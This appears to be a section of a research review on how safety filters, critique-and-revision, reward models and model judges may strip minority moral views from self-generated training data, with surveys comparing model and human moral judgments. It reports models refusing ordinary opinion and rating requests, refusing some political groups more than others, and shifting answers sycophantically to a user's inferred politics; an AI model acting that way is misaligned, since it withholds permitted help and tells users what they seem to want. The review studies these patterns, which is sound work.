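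*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) reports the experiment closest to this comparison. Two copies of the same base model trained on the same questions and candidate answers, but one learned from Democratic feedback and the other from Republican feedback. The test consisted of 160 survey questions that divide the two parties and did not appear in training. In all three model families tested, the copies moved apart in the expected political directions, and stronger preference training increased the separation.

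This experiment shows that feedback alone can change a model's political answers. It doesn't show whether feedback from models narrows those answers more than feedback from people, because the researchers varied the politics of the feedback but not whether it came from people or models. They also didn't train two copies on identical feedback, so they couldn't measure how much of the difference between the models' answers came from random variation between runs.

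*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared people's and language models' written answers to the same survey question, about how drone operators should handle respondents' data. Requests for deletion appeared 29.6% of the time in people's answers and 11.1% of the time in the models'. The models' answers were more alike in meaning, although each typically covered four themes and a person's covered only one. Fine-tuning on the models' answers might therefore produce broader individual answers but fewer requests for deletion than fine-tuning on people's. The researchers didn't train models on either set to test this.

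A training experiment should compare training on the model's own answers with training on another model's answers, because self-training and distillation may have different effects. Researchers should also test a version of the model-written data adjusted so that each view has the same share as in the human data. If the extra loss of minority views disappears, the cause is that models write fewer dissenting answers, and developers can correct this by changing the mix. If the extra loss remains, something else about model-written answers must be the cause, such as their greater similarity to one another.

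## Audits of safety filters, reward models and model judges

Researchers can test whether selection removes minority views without training a model. They can run answers that express different views through the checks a developer uses and record which ones pass. These audits show how a check treats an answer, but not what the next model learns from the answers that remain.

Suppose a developer asks a model whether abortion is morally acceptable, and the model would sometimes answer that it is wrong because it ends a human life. About 5% of Swedes hold this view and can lawfully express it. Before the developer uses the answer to train the next model, it may have to get past the model's tendency to refuse, a round of critique and revision, a harm classifier, a reward model or judge, and a cut-off that discards low-scoring answers. Developers combine these steps in different ways.

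### Refusal by the generator

A model may decline to answer at all. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems. In most of them, a scripted user revealed a political outlook before asking a question. In the conversations on abortion, the user asked whether it should be legal, then pressed twice for a direct answer. The table shows how often each system declined to give its own view.

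| System | User had revealed no views | All abortion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 76% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 100% | 78% |
| Grok 4.3 | 98% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 92% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% |

These figures overstate how much disappears, because Timoneda counts an answer as a refusal if it sets out both sides without choosing one. Such an answer may still represent the minority view well.

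Refusals can change how a system's stated opinions divide if it refuses some users more than others, or if the remaining answers don't keep their original proportions. Both happened here. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in 3% of its answers to everyone else. Mistral, by Timoneda's linear estimate, refused strongly conservative users about 24 percentage points more often than strongly liberal ones. When Mistral did take a position, it favoured legal abortion whatever the user's politics, while Grok's positions ranged from moderately to strongly restrictive. A model trained on Mistral's stated opinions would therefore lose a different side of the abortion debate from one trained on Grok's.

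Another audit, *Framing the Narrative* (2026), gave models a biography of the user. GPT-6 Luna refused 17% of the abortion prompts, compared with 2.4% of prompts across all topics, and Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72%, compared with 17.9%. Llama 4 Scout refused conservative users 13% of the time and liberal users 3%.

Small changes in settings can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to answer two moral questions about veterinary care almost every time under two settings, but in none of 480 trials when it had a set budget for reasoning before it answered. A developer who changed that setting while generating training data could unintentionally remove or restore a view.

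Refusals can also teach a moral view if they stay in the training data. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified the reasons models gave for refusing harmful requests and found that 70% of those reasons were ethical ones. The researchers point out that such refusals implicitly endorse the principles they appeal to. If a refusal called the case against abortion disrespectful to women, the next model would learn that judgment from it.

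### Critique and revision

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). To avoid refusals at the start, they generated answers with a model trained only to be helpful, then had the model criticise and rewrite each answer. One instruction was to identify specific ways in which the model's last response was "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal", and the next was to remove all such content.

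The first instruction is worded as if the answer has a fault. A model that associates opposition to abortion with sexism could find a fault in the example answer and rewrite the answer to say only that people disagree about a difficult question. Bai and colleagues repeated this step with principles drawn at random, so any of several revisions could remove an answer's conclusion. They report that harmfulness scores fell with more revisions, but a lower score could mean either that an answer became kinder or that it switched to the opposing view.

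They applied this step to prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, and ordinary questions about abortion were probably rare among those prompts. The risk is greater if a developer applies the same instructions to every prompt.

The original work also gives a reason not to blame model feedback too quickly. Anthropic's earlier assistant, trained on human feedback, often refused to answer controversial questions. Bai and colleagues attribute its evasiveness to crowdworkers who rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts. They designed Constitutional AI partly to fix this, using model feedback to train a model to engage and explain its objections.

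In the second phase, a model rates answers against the principles. Bai and colleagues combined the model's labels for harmlessness with human labels for helpfulness. They used only about ten principles, which they admit they chose in a "fairly ad hoc" way, and recommended that a wider group redevelop them. Reading the principles can't replace an audit because, as Timoneda notes, when a model supplies the examples, labels or rewards, the developer's written rules are at least one step removed from what the trained system does.

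### Harm classifiers

A harm classifier gives text a score or a label such as "hate" or "violence", and the developer discards whatever it flags. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) audited five commercial moderation services on seven datasets, looking only at text that should have passed. For each identity group, they divided the rate at which a service wrongly flagged text about that group by its overall rate of wrong flags. A ratio of 2 means the service wrongly flags text about the group twice as often as it wrongly flags text overall.

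The services wrongly flagged text about seven of the nine groups more often than other text. The exceptions were straight people and Christians. The reasons for the flags followed stereotypes, as the services tended to flag text about disability for self-harm and text about non-Christian religions for violence or hate. They might therefore flag a Muslim argument against abortion but pass a Christian one, though the audit did not test moral arguments. The services made fewer such mistakes on longer creative texts, such as film and television material, than on short posts by users. This is mildly encouraging because model answers also tend to be long.

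Xu and colleagues found in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) that methods for making models less toxic made them worse at handling African American English and text that mentions minority identities. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, published the same year, Dodge and colleagues found that a blocklist of words had disproportionately removed text by and about minorities from a large web dataset. Jarvis and colleagues worry that automated curation will do the same to reclaimed language, meaning words once used to abuse a group that its members now use themselves.

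Dialect is imperfect evidence about moral views because it concerns how people write, and speakers of the same dialect disagree about issues such as abortion. A filter could treat every dialect fairly and still remove an unpopular conclusion written in standard English. Bias against a style of writing and bias against a view overlap when the view's supporters use words that also appear in abuse. For example, a filter might pass "abortion is a grave wrong" but flag "abortion is murder", and the next model would then learn the view as a philosopher might put it but not as a protester would.

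Some developers use a prompted language model as the classifier, which brings the model's political leanings into the filter. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) assigned political personas to models and found that some personas consistently labelled more content as harmful than others. On politically targeted content, the models judged attacks on their persona's side more harshly than attacks on its opponents. Judgments divided more sharply along ideological lines in larger models. The experiment shows that what a model labels as harmful can change with its political leanings, although no developer would deliberately give a filter a partisan persona.

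### Whose opinions reward models favour

The reward model scores each answer that reaches it. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on 493 questions from Pew surveys of Americans and on PRISM, the collection of conversations about values. Each model scored every possible answer to a question, and Elle converted the scores into shares with the many-answer Bradley–Terry formula. Alignment is one minus the distance between these shares and those of a group of people, scaled so that 1 is a perfect match.

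On PRISM, alignment with all respondents ranged from 0.732 for the Beaver reward model to 0.930 for Pythia-7B. Alignment varied more by reward model than by group. But the groups ranked in a broadly similar order across reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the Pew questions, where 1 would mean identical orders. The reward models aligned best with people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 also ranked high. Some religious groups and people at the political extremes ranked low, and one would expect many minority moral views in these groups.

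Elle's method may explain part of this pattern. A reward model whose scores barely differ gives every answer a similar share, so it will seem closest to the groups whose members are most divided, even if it doesn't favour their opinions. The study also averages results over hundreds of questions, which could hide a large penalty for one minority view.

A perfect alignment score would not protect the view either. Suppose a model's answers on abortion divide 75/20/5, as the Swedish answers do, and a reward model's scores convert to the same shares. One round of selection from a large pool multiplies the two sets of shares together, and the 5% view falls to 0.4%. Elle also claims that any two reward models that rank answers in the same order will lead to the same trained model. That is true if training uses only the order, but in standard RLHF the size of the reward gap also matters, so two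 reward models that both rank a minority view last could reduce it by very different amounts.

Elle then tried to steer the reward models with three prompts. One was a first-person self-description, another told the reward model to answer as a member of a group, and the third stated the group through a survey question and its answer. The effect sizes were 0.086, 0.148 and 0.064, which are detectable but small, and most of the reward models matched the target groups better without any prompt. The proposal to alternate between rewards needs a separate reward for each group, and a developer can't count on getting those rewards by telling one reward model whom to imitate. However, Elle collected most of the data in 2024, and newer reward models may follow such prompts better.

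The reward models also scored non-committal answers differently. On a test where the correct answer is sometimes "unknown", Beaver never scored that answer highest, while the two Pythia reward models tended to. If the same pattern holds for moral questions, training with the Pythia models, unlike training with Beaver, would push answers towards neutrality.

Some of a reward model's preferences come from the language model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested ten reward models by having them score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Google's Gemma ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher, while those built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher. For positive questions,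 the Llama group also ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma group ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher.

To find the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from both families on identical preference data. The gap narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. It took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more to largely overcome the gap. Reward models that another team had trained with a different method still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs.

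One-word replies are very different from moral arguments, but the result suggests a risk for self-training. If a developer builds the reward model from the same base model that writes the answers, selection may favour what the generator already tends to say, even when people supplied every label. An experiment that compares human with model labels should therefore build both reward models from the same base model.

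### Model judges

A prompted judge can misplace the political centre. *PoliticsBench* (2026) had three model judges score a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced answer on a scale where positive scores meant left-leaning. The average scores were 50.1 for the left-leaning answer, −62.3 for the right-leaning one and 15.5 for the balanced one. A developer who used these judges to discard anything more than 55 points from zero would remove the right-leaning answer and keep the left-leaning one. But there was only one control answer of each kind, so the right-leaning one may have been more extreme than the left-leaning one.

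Hints about which answer is popular can also sway judges. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) gave nine models factual questions with cues such as a statement that most respondents had chosen option B. No model reached 91% accuracy under all four types of cue. Moral questions have no answer key for correcting a judge, so such hints could do more harm to a minority view, but the experiment didn't test that.

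A judge may also fail to return a score. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) reports that in August 2024, Llama-3.1-405B declined to rate the statement "It's okay to have an abortion". A pipeline that drops unscored answers would then lose every view on the subject, including the majority's.

A judge's answers to a political questionnaire are an unreliable guide to how it will score. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026), sixty-six models agreed most with left-wing Swiss politicians on a questionnaire, but sided most with centrist parties on referendums. Two models voted no on 83–94% of the referendums, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative.

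Questionnaire results also depend on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models leaned left by default and moved right of centre when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. Without that information, the models guessed that the user was a researcher or academic, and 75% of the time they picked the Democratic-leaning option as the answer such a person would expect. A developer's scoring instructions may well read as if a researcher wrote them, so auditors need to test a judge with the exact instructions the developer uses.

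### What unequal pass rates add up to

Suppose 70% of the answers that condemn abortion pass all of these checks, compared with 98% of the others. If 500 of 10,000 answers condemn abortion, 350 of them pass, along with 9,310 of the others, and the view's share falls from 5% to 3.6%. If each new model reproduces the share left by the previous round and its answers face the same checks, every round multiplies the ratio of condemning answers to other answers by 0.71. The view's share is about 1% after five rounds and 0.2% after ten. The overall pass rate rises from 96.6% towards 98% over the same rounds, so a developer who watches only that number would think the data was improving.

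Several mild steps can add up to a large loss. If each of five steps passes condemning answers at 93.5% of the rate for other answers, the combined ratio is the same 0.71. Revision can do similar damage without deleting any answers. If it turns 30% of the condemning answers into neutral ones each round, the view's share falls to 3.5% after one round and 0.8% after five.

A strict cut-off also magnifies the effect of small differences in score. Suppose scores for both kinds of answer follow bell curves of equal width, and condemning answers score half a standard deviation lower on average. If a developer keeps about 90% of the other answers, 78% of the condemning ones pass, and their share falls from 5% to 4.4%. If the developer keeps only the top 10% of the others, fewer than 4% of the condemning answers pass, and their share falls to 1.9%.

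When a condemning answer loses a comparison in preference training, DPO uses it as an example of what not to say rather than just discarding it.

These pass rates are invented, and real ones could be closer together.

### Separating harmful views from unpopular ones

Some rare views call for serious harm, so developers have good reason to filter them. A model that praised genocide as often as the public does would be dangerous however well it scored on pluralism. But a filter can block endorsement of a view and still let the model describe it. The Future of Free Speech's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2024) reproduces a policy from the AI company Cohere that forbids "promoting hatred or glorifying abuse". This rule, if enforced exactly, would stop a model from endorsing Nazism but let it explain Nazi beliefs to a history student.

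Real filters don't always distinguish depicting something from endorsing it. Proebsting and colleagues found that moderation services often flagged television violence even at levels that film ratings treat as acceptable. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) asked models to complete an abortion survey as various imaginary women. Llama-3.1-8B sometimes refused to fill it in at all because the answer options, which included the minority view, might stigmatise people who had had abortions.

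An audit can separate these cases by testing answers that argue for each view and answers that describe it. For example, the lawful minority answer on abortion argues that abortion is wrong, and the harmful one calls for attacks on clinics. The matching descriptions explain why some people hold each position. The table gives hypothetical pass rates for three filters that each pass 98% of majority answers.

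| What the filter responds to | Argues abortion is wrong | Describes that view | Calls for attacks on clinics | Explains why some people attack clinics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocacy of serious harm | 98% | 98% | 2% | 97% |
| Unpopular conclusions | 70% | 96% | 2% | 95% |
| Topic or wording | 70% | 70% | 2% | 40% |

An audit that tested only the calls for violence would give all three filters the same result. The second filter would reduce how often the next model endorses the minority view, and the third could also weaken that model's ability to represent the view. Among lawful answers that take a side, the second and third filters wrongly flag the minority view about nine times as often as average, by Proebsting and colleagues' measure.

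Auditors have to define serious harm before the test and independently of the filter. This is hard because some people consider abortion harmful in itself, while others consider opposition to it harmful. Both sides can more easily apply a definition based on the acts an answer recommends, such as violence against clinic staff, than one based on how offensive the answer's conclusion is.

The texts also have to match in length, tone and strength of argument. A model may argue a rare view badly because it trained on few examples of it, and a judge may then mark the answer down for its reasoning rather than its conclusion. This would be less of a problem if people who hold each view wrote the test answers. *Poli-Bias* (2026), an audit of how models treat rival countries, uses a paired design that would suit moral views. It runs the same scenario with the countries swapped and counts a refusal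 as unequal treatment only if the model refuses one version and not the other.

Auditors should record the pass rate at every step, how often revision changes an answer's conclusion, and the reward gap between opposing answers of equal quality. Estimating a pass rate near 90% to within two percentage points takes about 900 answers of each kind. Auditors also need to check refusals by hand. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, an automatic rule flagged 121 of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's answers as refusals, but in 118 of them the model had engaged with the question and declined only to give a number. Prompt wording also affects refusal rates. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) found a refusal rate of 5% for template-based prompts and 2% for model-written ones, a difference the researchers link to the templates' more leading wording.

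Finally, human raters should judge the same answers as the model judge, under the same instructions. If they also reject 30% of the well-argued cases against abortion, replacing the model judge with people would not prevent the loss of that view.

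## Surveys comparing moral judgments of models and people

Filters and judges can only choose among the answers a model generates, so if nearly all of those answers take one side, fairer selection will not restore the other. Surveys that put the same questions to finished models and to people show how one-sided the models' answers already are.

### Everyday preferences in five countries

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models with 15,000 adults. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India), matching each country's population on age, gender, education and region. Every participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests to a chatbot, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and picked a favourite from four short responses to each.

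For 70% of the requests, the responses varied along one of two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy and diversity. The survey questions behind these dimensions include whether abortion is justifiable, but the chatbot requests were not political, so the study measures people's broad outlook rather than their verdicts on moral issues.

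Each of these requests came with one response from each end of the dimension, a balanced response and the default answer of Llama-3.3-70B. Zhang and colleagues scored each person's choices as 1 if secular-rational or self-expressive, 0.5 if balanced and 0 if traditional or survival-oriented, then averaged the scores. The models wrote their own answers to the same requests, and a GPT-4o judge compared these with the balanced response. The judge matched the researchers' hand labels 80–91% of the time.

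In every country, people's scores varied widely around a centre close to "balanced". The models' scores in English almost all fell in the corner for secular-rational and self-expression values. Of the people surveyed, 59% leaned further towards traditional or survival values than any model did, on at least one of the two dimensions. In Hindi, some models' scores moved towards those values, so the same model's answers can favour different values in different languages.

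The results for people are less certain than those for models in this comparison. The main analysis excludes every choice of the default Llama answer, which Americans picked 61% of the time and Indians 35%. Many people evidently liked the default answer's content, or at least its wording. When those choices were included, people's scores shifted towards self-expression, though a substantial group in every country still leaned towards survival values.

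Leaving out those choices also makes each person's score noisy. If the two dimensions had equal numbers of requests, a typical American's score on each would come from about three choices. Someone who picked at random among the remaining responses would then score below 0.2 or above 0.8 about 30% of the time. In a country full of such people, the scores would form a single hump centred on "balanced", which is roughly what the survey found everywhere. Some of the spread is probably real disagreement, but measuring how much would require checking whether a person's choices on some requests predict their choices on others.

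### Why the choice of candidates matters

Suppose a rater thinks abortion is wrong, but all four candidate answers call it acceptable. She can only pick the clearest or kindest one, which the dataset then records as a vote for an answer she rejects. The developer learns which style she prefers, but not that she thinks abortion is wrong. Hiring more raters who disagree with the answers would not help, because they would have the same four to choose from.

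Zhang and colleagues found that when a model wrote four answers independently at a temperature of 1, the set included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time and at least one survival-oriented answer 30% of the time, averaged across models. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, since it varies the wording but not necessarily the values.

The proposed remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of answer in a set makes another answer of that kind less likely. A prompt does this by asking one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". With this prompt, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer rose to 53%, although the prompt mentions neither kind.

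To find out whether better candidates lead to better learning, the researchers took the prompts from PRISM and replaced the human raters with a model judge that always preferred one chosen value. They could then check whether training recovered a known preference. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama after fine-tuning and DPO. A score of 50% means training made no difference.

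| Value the judge preferred | Llama's answers, sampled independently | 21 models' answers, sampled independently | Llama's answers, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

One model asked for diverse answers was far more useful than 21 models sampled independently. Zhang and colleagues' claim that standard methods "fail" to learn these preferences from independent samples is a little strong, given the 62% and 68%. Negatively correlated sampling improved every result but one, although they say it improved all of them. The exception was the 8-billion-parameter model when it was given examples of survival-oriented answers in its prompt instead of being trained on them. It scored 43% with the new candidates and 49% with the 21 models' answers.

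The effect matters more in self-training, where the model being trained supplies the candidates. Suppose a model condemns abortion in 5% of its answers, and 5% of raters always pick a condemning answer when they see one, while the rest never do. Four independent answers include a condemning one 18.5% of the time, so raters select a condemning answer only 0.9% of the time. If the next model condemns abortion at that rate, the share selected falls to 0.2% in the following round. With negatively correlated sampling at 60% coverage, raters would select a condemning answer 3% of the time in every round. The share would hold steady because coverage would depend on whether the model can write such an answer when asked for variety, not on how often it does so by default.

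This protection lasts only as long as the model can still represent the view, and it depends on what the developer does with the votes. In a pooled dataset, the condemning answer now appears in most sets and loses in 95% of them, so DPO would repeatedly push the model away from it. That would not happen if the answer never appeared. Negatively correlated sampling reveals a minority preference, but the developer still needs something like separate rewards to act on it.

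Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues built this way, records who made each choice, so it supports such methods. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries, and at least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts. Even so, ten people drawn at random have a 60% chance of including nobody from a 5% minority. The raters also had to know some English and tended to be well educated. The developers' instructions for generating the shared prompts excluded politics and human rights, so disagreement about abortion would have to come from conversations that raters started themselves.

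### Dilemmas that divide people

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared the explicit moral judgments of models and people. They collected posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers say whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each post as a neutral dilemma. Because models may have memorised the original posts, the researchers kept only the 7.2% that the model never recognised as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, each of which gave a verdict of acceptable or unacceptable and a reason.

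Ten models judged each dilemma as many times as commenters had. The gap between the percentage of commenters and the percentage of model answers that called the behaviour acceptable averaged 23 to 25 points for the GPT models and about 30 for most others. A "council" that drew each answer from a randomly chosen model had a slightly smaller gap of 22 points. The models closely matched commenters when at least 90% of them agreed, but when commenters split almost evenly, the gap grew to about 30 points for the council and 34 for the GPT models, which usually answered "acceptable" in those cases.

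Part of this pattern is arithmetic. A model that always gives the majority's verdict has a gap equal to the share of people who dissent, which is 5 points when 5% dissent and 45 points when 45% do. The close match on high-consensus dilemmas therefore doesn't show that models preserve the views of small minorities, because a model could lose every 5% view in the dataset and still look well aligned on those dilemmas.

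Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons that models and people gave for their judgments, and found that models relied more heavily on a few values. A classifier extracted 3,783 different expressions of value, which the researchers grouped into 60 values. The ten values that models mentioned most made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's top ten made up 35.2% of theirs. Nine values appeared on both lists. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

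Some of that difference may come from the classifier. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compared the morals that people and models draw from stories. GPT-4o labelled 35.9% of the human morals as containing none of ten standard values, but only 2.6% of the model-written ones. When Gemini did the labelling, the figures were 4.8% and 0.1%. Models write in terms that other models easily classify as values. Untidy human reasons might therefore be spread over many rare labels partly because the classifier interprets them less accurately, though this probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 35% and 82%.

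### Personas and moral profiles

Russo and colleagues gave the models personas to address the objection that one model, asked the same question 32 times, can't be expected to answer like 32 different people. Developers also use personas to vary training data. One version assigned each answer an age and gender drawn from what commenters had disclosed. Another inferred age, gender and political leaning from the forums where each commenter was active. The gaps were 29 and 27 points, larger than those of the GPT models without personas. Age and gender may be poor predictors of how people judge questions such as whether someone should pay for a brother's degree.

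Dynamic Moral Profiling prompts a model with the reasons a person might give instead of a description of the person. The researchers first counted how often commenters appealed to each of the 60 values overall (G₀). For each topic, they then estimated separate frequencies from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 10·G₀, which keeps a topic close to the overall pattern but lets it differ. Before each answer, they drew a short list of weighted values from the topic's frequencies and told the model to judge the dilemma by them, so one answer might rest mainly on honesty and the next on child welfare.

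The average gap fell from the council's 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most divided dilemmas. The ten most common values made up 51.3% of mentions, down from 81.6%. Profiles built from the six broad categories of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of moral judgment, brought no improvement, so the detail of the 60 values seems to matter.

The 5-point error looks too small. With 32 judgments per dilemma, the dataset's average, a model that exactly matched the commenters' rates of condemnation and approval would still miss by about 7 points on evenly split dilemmas because of sampling noise alone. An error of 5 points is plausible only if those dilemmas drew about twice as many comments as average, or if something other than independent sampling reduced the errors. The researchers also built the profiles from all the human reasons in the dataset, including reasons given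 for the dilemmas they tested. The prompt supplied the values, so their wider range is also unsurprising.

Even so, the method showed that the models could reason from values they almost never expressed unprompted. This is good evidence that the range of values they endorse had narrowed more than the range they can represent. However, nobody asked people who hold these rarely expressed values whether the reasoning represented their views fairly.

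### Surveys of newer models

Russo and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and later models' answers are not obviously more varied. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4, 2,262 requests for advice with two possible courses of action. Ten people chose between the same actions. When people split evenly, 20 answers from one model agreed more than 91% of the time on average. Single answers from ten models of different families agreed at least 83% of the time. If the ten models had chosen at random, the more popular action would have received about 62% of the answers on average.

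The scenarios concern empathy, assertiveness, impulsiveness and emotional control, which are not quite moral views. But even leading models went against a strong human consensus in 15–20% of cases, so models don't always converge on the majority's answer. For example, 90% of raters advised a manager to hide her fear of layoffs from her team, but Claude Sonnet 4 told her to admit it. Self-training on such answers would replace the majority's position with a minority one.

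People and models can also agree on a verdict for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon (2026) had people and models label 500 moral cases and give their reasons. The models often matched the human majority's label but put different weight on considerations such as harm, respect, promises and what people deserve. If a developer keeps answers whose verdict matches the majority's and trains on their reasoning as well, a minority's reasons could disappear even from answers whose verdict the minority shares.

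*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that most frontier models resemble a value profile at the edge of the human range, made up of the values that people most readily approve of. On its measure of deviation, closed models averaged 87% above the human baseline and open models 43%, with individual models ranging from 22% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 186% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) reports a similar finding from a survey of simulated respondents, run on models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. Replacing human respondents with such models would undercount people who admit to bad motives.

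The evidence is mixed. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) compares the values behind ways of escaping a two-option dilemma. The five most common of its 16 values made up 69% of the human total and between 64% and 75% of the totals for six models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. By that measure, the models were about as varied as people. A list of 16 values hides differences that a list of 60 would show, but the task may also matter, because it asked for new options, whereas Russo and colleagues asked for a verdict. Some less common values still had smaller shares in the models than among people. Adaptability, for example, made up 6% of the human total and between 0% and 3.3% of the models' totals.

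### When a population is the right yardstick

These surveys all use people's answers as the standard, but they draw on different groups of people. Reddit commenters are a self-selected group who enjoy judging strangers, and those who agree with the verdicts already posted may not bother to reply. The raters in Taubenfeld and colleagues' study came mostly from the United States and the United Kingdom. YouGov's samples are much more representative, although respondents judged answers to questions they had not asked. The same view can be underrepresented in a model compared with Reddit commenters and overrepresented compared with people in Indonesia.

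Forced choices can make models look more uniform than they are. Taubenfeld and colleagues told the models to recommend a single action, while people could say that the options were about equal, which they did 7% of the time. Russo and colleagues allowed only "acceptable" or "unacceptable". When forced to choose, a model that leans slightly one way and would normally explain both sides will give the same verdict every time. But Zhang and colleagues let models answer freely and still found that their views clustered together, so the answer format can't be the only cause.

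Results from one set of scenarios may not carry over to another. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) surveyed 132 people on 20 scenarios and found that a model's agreement with them on a basic case was a poor predictor of whether its judgment would shift as theirs did when the circumstances changed. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B agreed with people on only 35% of the basic cases, but its judgments shifted much as theirs did. Questionnaires are an even less reliable guide to how models judge scenarios. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that every model described itself as fairly unimpulsive, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

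A deeper objection is that a good adviser should not vary its answers as a population does. Someone who asks whether to report a colleague wants one considered answer, and would be alarmed if it changed when she asked again. A person asked the same question 20 times would also repeat her answer. Taubenfeld and colleagues accept this objection and present their comparison as a way to diagnose models' behavior, not as a target for models to match. They add that an adviser who consistently favors one side when advising millions of people pushes them all in the same direction, and that switching to another model does little to avoid this because the models agree with one another.

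The objection to repeated sampling may hold for advice, but it largely fails for training data. A developer who generates 10,000 answers to train the next model is drawing repeated samples, and the next model learns from their distribution. If the model gives the same answer every time, which can be sensible in an adviser, the dataset contains no dissent. Repeated sampling is therefore the right test for self-training, provided the researchers use the same prompts and settings as the developer.

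These surveys can't show whether self-generated data caused the gaps they found, because they did not vary the mix of human and synthetic data used to train the models. Similar web text or similar human raters could also explain why the 21 models agree across companies. The surveys measured most models only once, so they can't show whether the gap grows from one round of self-training to the next.

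## Observation of released models: similar answers and change over time

If self-training were already removing uncommon views, each generation of models should give more uniform answers than the last. Most research on uniformity, including the surveys of moral judgments, compares models at a single moment, but a few studies measure change over time.

### Similar answers within and between models

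In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how much models repeat themselves and one another when a request has many good answers. They collected 26,070 such requests from WildChat, 58% of which asked for creative writing. They had more than 70 models each answer 100 of the requests 50 times, and they describe 25 of the models in detail.

The researchers compared answers using an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and calculated how closely the lists for two answers matched. Identical texts score 1, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, one model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about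 success and wealth.

Developers may use several teacher models to try to make synthetic data more varied, but Jiang and colleagues warn that these models can still supply much the same material. They mention shared data sources and contamination from synthetic data as possible causes of the similarity, but they didn't test either.

The researchers also examined how models score answers that divide people. Twenty-five people rated each of 750 answers, and 25 people judged each of 500 pairs. The researchers compared these ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four model judges. The models' scores tracked the average human rating less well when answers were of similar quality or when raters disagreed.

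Some of that drop would occur even with a perfect judge. If individual ratings of an answer have a standard deviation of one point, an average of 25 ratings is typically off by 0.2 points. If the answers' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.5, a judge that predicted them exactly would have a correlation of 0.93 with the measured averages. Among answers whose true averages have a standard deviation of only 0.2, the correlation would be 0.71.

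### The dispute over the evidence

In the best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind*, 25 models responded to a request for a metaphor about time, and their answers reportedly formed just two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. They put a similar request to 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and had Claude Fable 5 record what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. A weaver appeared in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. They then labelled 2,150 answers that the original team had collected from 43 open models, and found a river in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%.

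The answers therefore had one dominant image and many rare ones. Time also produced some of the least varied answers among the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it was a favourable example for the original argument.

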